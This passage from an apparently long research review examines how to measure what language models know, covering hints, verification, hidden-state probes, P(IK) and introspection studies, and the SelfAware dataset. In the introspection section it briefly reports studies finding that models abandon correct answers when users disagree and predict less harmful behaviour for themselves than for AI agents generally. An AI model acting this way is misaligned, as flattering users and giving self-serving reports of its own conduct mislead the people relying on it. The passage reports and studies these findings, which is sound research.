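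For dictionary words, it may not matter much which explanation is right. A model that finds "unilateralism" by searching must still know the word and roughly what it means. The difference matters more for facts, because a hint can let a model guess an answer it never learned.

Xia and colleagues also tested their hint outside vocabulary, on 120 capitals, 90 chemical elements and 90 multiplications of two-digit numbers. It recovered 2.0% of the recognized failures, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint. This doesn't show that such hints fail for facts in general, because each model persistently failed on only 96 to 101 of the 300 items, and many of those may have been multiplications, where the start of the answer is little help.

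Sok and colleagues gave first-token hints on ordinary factual questions, which provides better evidence about facts. The hint corrected about two-thirds of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. Many of the recovered answers were therefore near misses. However, only someone who already has the answer can give the hint. Llama 3.1 8B gained little from trying 36 possible first characters and choosing among the results by its own scores, because it usually scored its original wrong start highest.

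### Self-reports and measured signals

People notice when a word is on the tip of their tongue. Xia and colleagues let models reply "TOT" if they felt they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, and "DK" if they didn't know it. If these replies were informative, "TOT" should be more common for words the model failed to recall but recognized than for words it neither recalled nor recognized. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of a "TOT" reply for recognized words divided by the odds for unrecognized ones. A ratio of 1 means the reply doesn't distinguish the two.

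When they asked right after rejecting a model's wrong answer, the odds ratio was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50, so a modest relationship is still possible. The comparison also depends on recognition, which only weakly predicts whether a hint will recover a word, so it doesn't directly test whether models can tell which words they could recall with a hint.

How often a model replied "TOT" depended mostly on the model and the prompt. Across the 1,503 English words, Gemma 3 27B gave that reply 4 times and Mistral 7B gave it 1,468 times. Llama 3.1 70B gave it 10 times in new conversations, but for 78% of its recognized failures when asked after a rejected answer.

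Other signals were better at predicting whether a model would fail to name a word. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two languages:

| Signal | AUC for failure against success |
|---|---|
| Variation among the 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| P(True) for the model's own answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognize the word | 0.52–0.70 |
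| Confidence rating that the model writes out | 0.50–0.59 |
| How often the other five models failed on the word | 0.86–0.93 |

None of the model's own signals reliably separated recognized from unrecognized failures. The last row limits what can be concluded from the others, because the best predictor of one model's failure was whether other models had failed. A probe may therefore mostly detect that a word is hard for any model. That is useful for deciding when to distrust an answer, but it is little evidence of self-knowledge.

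### Generating and verifying facts

Researchers can also test a model by showing it one proposed answer and asking whether it is right. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this ability develops by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text only stated the facts. In the tests, the models had to supply the answer, accept the right one and reject a wrong one.

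All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other at some stages of training, even though both tests concern the same training sentence.

When the researchers changed the facts and trained the models on the new answers, the models generated only the new answers, but in verification they accepted both the new and the old ones as correct. The new training text contained no statement that the old answers were wrong. A verification test therefore needs plausible wrong answers as well as correct ones, as with P(True).

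Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the model is shown one right and one wrong score for a game and judges them independently, it will accept only the right one in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in about 27%.

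These figures exaggerate the gap between verification and generation, because random guessing gets about half of verification questions right but almost never gets a basketball score right. GPT-5.4 averaged 84% on verification and 50% on generation, a gap of 34 points. If verification is rescaled so that guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, its 84% becomes 68% and the gap shrinks to 18 points.

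### Recall after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also lower recall scores while barely changing recognition scores. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. The model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its score on MMLU's non-medical multiple-choice questions rose from 64.8% to 65.5%.

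Those benchmarks cover different facts, so the researchers also put a subset of the TriviaQA questions into both formats. The open score fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while the multiple-choice score barely changed. It looks as though the model kept the facts but lost the ability to recall them.

Most of the drop in accuracy, though, came from how the answers were written. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was in the wrong format or too wordy for an exact match. The medical training data had paired each answer with an explanation, so the model had learned to add explanations. Adding four example questions and answers to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300.

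Multiple-choice scores can also fall. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the same training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 64.8% to 49.0% and the 3B model's from 58.7% to 45.9%. A drop in only one format is a reason to read the answers before deciding what the model has lost.

### Choosing a test

Closed-book recall is the right criterion for predicting what people will get when they type in a question, provided the grader accepts a correct answer in any reasonable form. Recognition is more relevant when a model already has candidate answers, for instance when it has to choose between conflicting search results. Verification suits a model that checks other people's claims, as long as the score counts both the false claims the model accepts and the true ones it rejects.

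Recall with a hint is most useful to developers who want to know whether a wrong answer is worth trying to fix without new training data. The test also needs an attempt without the hint for comparison, and a way to estimate how often the hint would let a model guess the answer. For the Boardwalk question, "It starts with O" would be a fairly generous hint, since few famous bands have names that start with O.

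## Knowledge read from a model's internal states

A probe on Gemma's hidden states ranked the two right answers to the Volvo B58 question highest, although Gemma would usually answer "BMW". Researchers need a definition of knowledge that applies to both hidden states and output to decide whether the hidden states hold more of it.

### Knowledge as a ranking

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, they pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. Given some score $S$ for answers, the model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

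$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a tie counts as a failure. Knowledge of the fact, $K$, is the average of $K_q$ over all wordings of the question. The model has full knowledge if $K = 1$, which means every pair is in the right order under every wording.

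The definition works with any score. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, and *Inside-Out* tests three of these:

- The answer probability is the model's probability of generating the whole answer.
- The length-normalized probability is $P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, so that long answers don't lose merely because they are long.
- P(True), the rival to SliCK's criterion, is the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct.

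An internal score can also use the model's intermediate computations. *Inside-Out* scores an answer by using a linear probe to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

Here are invented scores for two correct and three wrong answers to the Boardwalk question:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis (correct) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
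| The band Oasis (correct) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| The Stone Roses | 3 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Inspiral Carpets | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Happy Mondays | 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. By probability, "Oasis" ranks above Inspiral Carpets and Happy Mondays but below the Stone Roses, and "The band Oasis" ranks below all three, so $K_q$ is 2/6. Length normalization makes the ranking worse here because the wrong answers are longer than "Oasis". It also did worse on the Volvo question, where it got 2 of the 8 pairs right, compared with 3 for plain probability and 5 for P(True).

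A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance, which requires more than one question.

The definition depends only on how the answers are ranked, not on how high their scores are. For the Volvo question, the probe's highest score was only 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so it rated all six answers as more likely wrong than right. The ranking was still perfect, so the definition counts this as full knowledge.

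### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues compared these scores for Llama, Mistral and Gemma on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For 64% of questions, the gold answer was not among the 1,000 samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any external score for every model and every type of question. Its relative gap over the best external score averaged 40% (0.7 against 0.5, for example) and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap is small because P(True), the best external score throughout, did well on that model. The gap would be considerably larger against the other two external scores.

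In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% of questions if we also require that no sample gave a correct answer in any wording and that the gold answer had a probability below 1%. This is about one in eight of the questions for which all 1,000 samples were wrong. The model's failure to generate these answers was tested only with this prompt, without the reasoning that can help models recall facts.

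The probe was far from perfect at picking answers:

| How the answer is chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the gold answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

When the samples included a correct answer, the probe ranked a correct one first only a little over half the time. The method in the third row also can't be used in practice, because adding the gold answer requires already knowing it.

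The full definition requires the rankings to hold when a question is rephrased, but the study used only one wording of each question, so it didn't test this. The measure of full knowledge is also sensitive to grading errors, because one mislabeled answer can make a perfect ranking look imperfect or an imperfect one look perfect.

### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe learns from labeled examples, so its success may come from that training rather than from the model's internal states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an older language model. They trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each word had a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A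 small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to build such controls for anything larger than a word. For facts, Gekhman and colleagues relied on a linear probe and kept the test facts out of its training data. But their filters allow the same record label or manufacturer to be a correct answer in both training and testing, so the probe could learn that some companies are often the right answer. This can't fully explain the gap, because it also appeared for questions about spouses, where answers rarely repeat.

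If a probe trains on a model's ordinary answers, the right ones come mostly from questions the model knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe could then learn to tell known questions from unknown ones, which is possible even before the model answers, instead of right answers from wrong ones. To avoid this, the researchers used questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. However, every right answer in the training set matched the gold answer exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature of 2. The probe may have learned to favor names written the way the dataset writes them, and the gold answers that the researchers added to the test are written that way too.

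Simple features of the text can identify correct answers about as well as a probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer from four samples on 34 of 39 questions. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line succeeded on 35, mostly by avoiding answers that a program couldn't read. Short names offer fewer such cues, but a text-only comparison is easy to run and would have been useful in *Inside-Out*.

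Another control is to train the probe on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used only hidden states from the question to predict whether each of three models would answer correctly. Another model's states generally worked about as well as the model's own. One reason is that two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could do well by detecting hard questions. When just one of the two was right, the model's own states did about 5% better on factual questions and no better on math. Ranking answers to the same question avoids the problem of difficulty, but another model's states might rank Gemma's candidate answers just as well. The ranking would then be weak evidence about Gemma in particular.

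Probes also tend to fail on material unlike their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for correctness don't transfer reliably to markedly different tasks, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) cites probes that failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. *Inside-Out* trains and tests its probe on the same four types of question, so the probe may rely on a signal that works for those types, such as questions about spouses and record labels, but not for others, such as questions about a band's first gig.

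### Information that the model doesn't use

Even if a probe finds real information in the hidden states, the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing information from the hidden states of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. After that information was removed, BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Removing detailed information about parts of speech cut it to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% after removing the same amount of information at random. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

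*Inside-Out*'s definition of hidden knowledge doesn't require the model to use the information. But the objection matters to anyone who wants the model to state what a probe can read. Simhi and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to that goal, because shifting the hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers corrected some errors.

### Choosing the external scores

Showing that a model has hidden knowledge requires an internal score that outperforms every possible external score. Nobody can test them all, so a better external score could always match the internal one.

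Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, show how much the choice of output score matters. For each of 12 models, they took the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 50 questions and used it to score new answers. They compared this internal score with cloze scoring, which uses the probability of the answer's text, and lettered scoring, which shows the model all the options and uses the probabilities of their letters. On three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the internal score did better than cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons but worse than the best lettered score in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. A comparison with cloze scoring alone would have suggested that the models had hidden knowledge in almost every case.

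The exception was TruthfulQA, where the internal score beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a version that used the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy, so the internal score seems to detect mainly whether an answer sounds true by itself. The outputs of larger models also caught up with the internal score.

None of the three external scores in *Inside-Out* lets the model compare answers side by side. Since the definition counts pairs of answers, an obvious addition would be to show the model two answers at a time and ask which is right. P(True)'s advantage over the answer probability suggests that another external score may well do even better than P(True).

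Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a detector on a combination of signals available without hidden states, such as the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement between samples. Adding hidden states raised the AUC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement, because the identifiers in the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98 for one model.

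This comparison is also fairer because both sides learn from labeled examples. In *Inside-Out*, the probe had 2,000 labeled questions, while the external scores had none. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) has a similar imbalance. It reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's text output, especially for less common statistics. But the linear model can also learn from the known values what a typical figure looks like. To partly address this, the paper trains a linear model on other statistics, and that model still beats the text output without any labels for the target statistic.

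### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked for the point at which a model loses a judgment that a probe can read. They used logic problems with yes-or-no answers because an earlier test with written conclusions had been uninformative. In that test, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did.

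Qwen3-0.6B was asked whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to all of them and so scored exactly 50%. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, on types of argument it hadn't seen in training.

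Villuri and colleagues then examined the margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. The margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, so most of the model's judgment of validity had reached the output. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

If, for example, valid conclusions had margins around 4 and invalid ones around 2, the model would say YES to both, but a threshold of 3 would separate them. The researchers fitted one such threshold on 29 of the 30 types of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same result without labels, because half the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%, mainly by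 shifting the margins to center on zero.

The pattern held across 90 combinations of models, phrasings, answer words and option orders. Accuracy was lower when the margins were centered further from zero, but the ranking of the conclusions changed much less.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can distinguish three situations:

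| Situation | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing that reads the existing states with a linear probe |

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems. The probe's lead of 0.08 over the margin suggests that concealed knowledge played a smaller part. That lead shrank to about 0.01 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

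The researchers also tested the model on mazes, where it had to judge whether a series of moves ended at a given position. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, which is close to the "absent" situation. With two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70, so real cases can fall between the three situations. "Absent" also means only that a linear probe found nothing, and a more complex probe might find something.

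In the logic problems, the probe partly picked up how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe given the conclusions without the premises still had an AUC of 0.82, because a sentence with an added "not" often sounds less plausible. When the false conclusion instead swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, that probe's AUC fell to 0.59, but the probe given the premises reached 0.92. This shows that the model had, to some extent, checked the conclusions against the premises.

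### Why logic doesn't settle the case of recall

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on how the answers rank, and adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. On the Volvo question, Gemma's P(True) score was 0.941 for the wrong answer "BMW" and 0.926 for the right answer "Volvo", so no threshold accepts "Volvo" and rejects "BMW".

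The tasks also require different things. In the logic problems, the prompt contains all the necessary information and the model only has to say yes or no. To name the band at the Boardwalk, it has to recall a fact from its weights. Moving one yes-or-no threshold wouldn't fix the recall failures that Sok and colleagues studied, in which the first token of the correct answer was readable at a middle layer but got too little support at the last step.

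The logic result is still a reason to check the output more thoroughly before calling knowledge hidden. At 8 billion parameters, the probe barely outperformed the margin, whereas *Inside-Out* found gaps of 14% to 57% in models of about that size. More knowledge may be hidden in factual recall, or the external scores may have been too weak.

The 9% figure is open to the same doubt because it compares the probe with the model's generated answers, not with P(True). A gold answer that never appears in 1,000 samples could still get the highest P(True) of the candidates. Asking the model to check each candidate would then identify the answer without access to its hidden states. Counting these cases would show how much of the 9% is only hard to generate and how much can't be found from the model's output at all.

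## What a model says it knows

Self-report is a more accessible criterion than hidden states, which few people can read. Anyone can ask a model whether it knows which band first played at the Boardwalk. A fact might count as known if the model says it knows it, if it answers instead of replying "I don't know", or if it gives a confidence above some threshold, such as 80%.

A model's own report of what it knows is a poor criterion by itself, because a model that claims to know everything would meet it for every fact. How often a model declines to answer also depends on the prompt and the language, and how often it replies that a word is on the tip of its tongue depends mostly on which model it is. Confidence ratings vary by model too. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could remember which items they had read and which they had imagined. The odds of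 a higher confidence rating differed 40-fold between models but did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers. An 80% confidence threshold could therefore mean very different things for different models, so self-reports need to be checked against another criterion, such as repeated sampling.

### Before or after the answer

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the Boardwalk question, "Oasis", in 40% of runs and names other bands in the rest. If we ask it beforehand how likely it is to get the question right, the ideal reply is 40%. After it answers, its ideal confidence is 100% if it said "Oasis" and 0% if it said "The Stone Roses".

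A report made after the answer, such as P(True), is a judgment about the world, in this case about who played at the Boardwalk. A second model with more knowledge of Manchester bands could make that judgment better, even with no information about the first model. A report made before the answer is about the model itself, since different models know different facts.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models tend to judge their own answers plausible, which makes it harder for them to spot mistakes afterwards. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them improved its judgment.

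### P(IK), a forecast of the sampling test

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which a model estimates before answering. They added an extra output to models with up to 52 billion parameters to give this probability at the end of a question, and trained each model together with its new output.

For each training question, they drew 30 answers at temperature 1. If 12 were right, the training data contained the question 12 times with the label "I know" and 18 times with "I don't know". When $k$ of $n$ answers are right, training tries to minimize

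$$L(p) = -k \log p - (n-k)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = k/n$, or 0.4 in this case. P(IK) is therefore a forecast of how the model would do in a sampling test, and it inherits that test's weaknesses, such as treating scattered and consistent wrong answers alike and counting lucky guesses as knowledge. As Kadavath and colleagues note, a model that picks numbers from 1 to 100 at random would be right about 75% of the time when asked for a composite number (one with smaller factors, such as 15).

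P(IK) is closer to a probe than to a statement in the model's output. The researchers also tried training models to state their confidence in words, from 0% to 100%, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

After training on trivia, the largest model's P(IK) separated new trivia questions that the model usually got right from the others with an AUC of 0.86. Without further training, the AUC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing code, 0.62 on math word problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. P(IK) was often too low on unfamiliar tasks.

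P(IK) also depends on text in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, but rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame. A high P(IK) is therefore evidence that the model can answer the question, but not that the fact is in its weights.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A model could accurately report what it knows by judging how hard a question is in general. Anyone who goes to pub quizzes could predict in the same way that most models know who made *Definitely Maybe* and that fewer know which drummer Oasis replaced.

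Models' confidence ratings partly reflect how famous the subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, ratings were higher for facts that the model had answered correctly before, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Claude's ratings correlated about equally with fame and actual knowledge (0.38 and 0.39), while GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with fame (0.31 against 0.21).

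The standard control is to have another model make the same predictions. If $y_A$ records which questions model $A$ gets right, $r_A$ is $A$'s own report, $r_B$ is model $B$'s prediction for $A$, and $S$ measures how well predictions fit results, then

$$\text{self-advantage of } A = S(r_A, y_A) - S(r_B, y_A)$$

If this is zero or negative, $A$'s reports are no better than an outsider's. Model $B$ may simply be better at predicting, so the test should also be run with the models' roles swapped. The two models also need to know different facts, or the test has little to detect.

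Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design, trained on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly:

| Questions | Average P(IK) from model A | Average P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

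Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it got right, but only by 5 to 7 points. Each was also trained to predict the other's results. B predicted its own results better than A did (an AUC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's results equally well (0.863). P(IK) seems to contain some information about the particular model, and much more about the question.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, which the researchers attribute to Qwen knowing more of the material. When they saw only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting whether either model would answer correctly, with accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen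 in one comparison. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would have scored at least as well.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models by their choices rather than by their statements about what they know. In his game, a model could answer a difficult question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim was to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can tell what it knows should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, and for some models he also controlled for their estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many of the 17 models still showed some ability to choose well, but the correlation between their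 choices and their earlier results never exceeded 0.3. Ackerman didn't compare the choices with other models' predictions, so part of that correlation may reflect difficulty that his controls missed.

The probe results also support this. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states had a small advantage on facts on which two models differed. The advantage appeared from the early to middle layers onward, which would fit a model retrieving a fact from its own weights.

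### Grammar, affective states and behavior

Other researchers have run stricter tests of self-report, though not on factual knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 open models pairs of sentences. They measured each model's preference in two ways, by which sentence it gave a higher probability and by which it called better English when asked. If the replies drew on privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks, they should match the model's own probabilities better than they match a near twin's. The twins included copies of one model that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

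The analysis focused on 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar models, but showed no additional match with its own probabilities. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

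This design could also work for facts, using the probability of "Oasis" instead of the probability of a sentence. But twins trained on the same text would probably know mostly the same facts, so the test would need many questions to find enough on which their knowledge differed.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then asked the models to rate these states from 0 to 9 during conversations. In the cases where probe scores and ratings had a clear positive association, the score before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, and the score after it explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's score by about three standard deviations, but a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. The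 score after the question may also have reflected the rating that the model was about to give.

A question displaces a passing state but not a fact in the weights, so that part of the result doesn't carry over directly. The ratings' lack of specificity is more relevant. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A confidence number could likewise reflect something other than knowledge, such as how famous the band is.

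Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. In one, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when a user disagreed, separately for each exam subject, and asked it to predict those rates. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones, the latter both with and without reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, along with the result for "Capability", an evaluation based on exam subjects and the closest of the nine to factual knowledge:

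| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
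| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Other models' answers therefore predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. Some of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior, a difference of only 0.02.

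The Capability column could show little self-knowledge, because largely the same subjects were hard for all the models and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. Models differ more on single facts than on whole subjects. The bias in self-reports may matter more in practice. When a question was about the model itself instead of AI agents in general, predicted rates of harmful behavior fell by 0.15 on average, while predicted scores on Capability rose. A model's claims about what it knows may also be biased in its favor.

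Models also had no advantage in predicting their own behavior from their past results. An outside model given the same results made better predictions (0.28 against 0.19). *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that a model's record of past attempts helps predict which new ones will succeed, even among questions that other models find equally hard, so the record does contain information about that particular model.

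### Evidence for privileged access

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character of their continuation of "Early in 1931, the". At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common property. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on facts about its own replies, and fine-tuned other models on the same facts. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B was right about its own replies 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own replies 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap.

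Song, Mahowald and Hu object that this comparison doesn't control for how similar the models are. A model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama just as well. Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers this objection. They changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training that contained no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new replies 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%, even though the old and new versions were very similar.

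However, the ability was narrow. Models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the main character of a story, and had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user's doubts. When Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training, models learned to predict the behavior they were trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, and the gains didn't transfer broadly.

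Two newer studies didn't train models on self-reports. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted their own behavior better, on average, than other models did, on tasks such as naming the fifth word of a future reply. It didn't use near twins either, so the objection about similarity still applies. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters with random preferences, for instance about the noise and price of washing machines. Early in training, the model's choices were already good, but the correlation between its stated and actual preferences was only 0.25. It later rose to 0.83. General knowledge can't explain that improvement, because the preferences were random. However, smaller models in the main experiment never learned to report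 their preferences accurately.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined a test closer to factual knowledge. In the original study, models learned from examples to report whether a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or a text contradicting it was dominating their internal computations. The models chose correctly among three labels 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% to 55% of the time on one model and 50% to 57% on the other. The models could therefore have based their reports on the names rather than on their internal states.

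Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, which would require a model to represent its own states as its own. Binder and colleagues' models may instead have simulated their reply internally and then read off its second character. Simulation would be good enough, if it worked, for someone who only wants accurate reports of what a model knows.

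But a model might predict that it will answer "The Stone Roses" without any indication that this answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could simulate its range of possible answers and convert their probabilities into a confidence number. If "Oasis" had a probability of 0.4 and the rest were spread over many bands, the model could reasonably report uncertainty. But a model that always answers "Inspiral Carpets" when asked for Oasis's earlier name would simulate itself perfectly and report complete confidence, even though the answer is wrong.

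## Datasets of questions nobody can answer

Researchers normally have to find out what a particular model knows before they can check its report of what it knows. Questions that nobody can answer seem to make this step unnecessary, because every model should decline them. Two datasets from 2023, SelfAware and KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions), are based on this idea, and researchers still use both.

### SelfAware

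Yin and colleagues, who adapted the four quadrants to language models, collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts, who could use search engines, judged each question independently. The dataset includes only the 1,032 candidates that all three judged unanswerable. It also includes 2,337 answerable questions from three older datasets: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA. A program picked the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions.

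The researchers sorted a random 100 of the unanswerable questions into five categories by hand, so the shares are rough. Some examples are shortened here:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Would you rather go into space or explore the deep sea? |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Are we alone in the universe? |
| Philosophical | 23% | How come god was born from nothingness? |
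| Imagination | 15% | What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050? |
| Too many variables | 10% | John has 24 dollars and spends 3 or 5 a week. How long will it last? |

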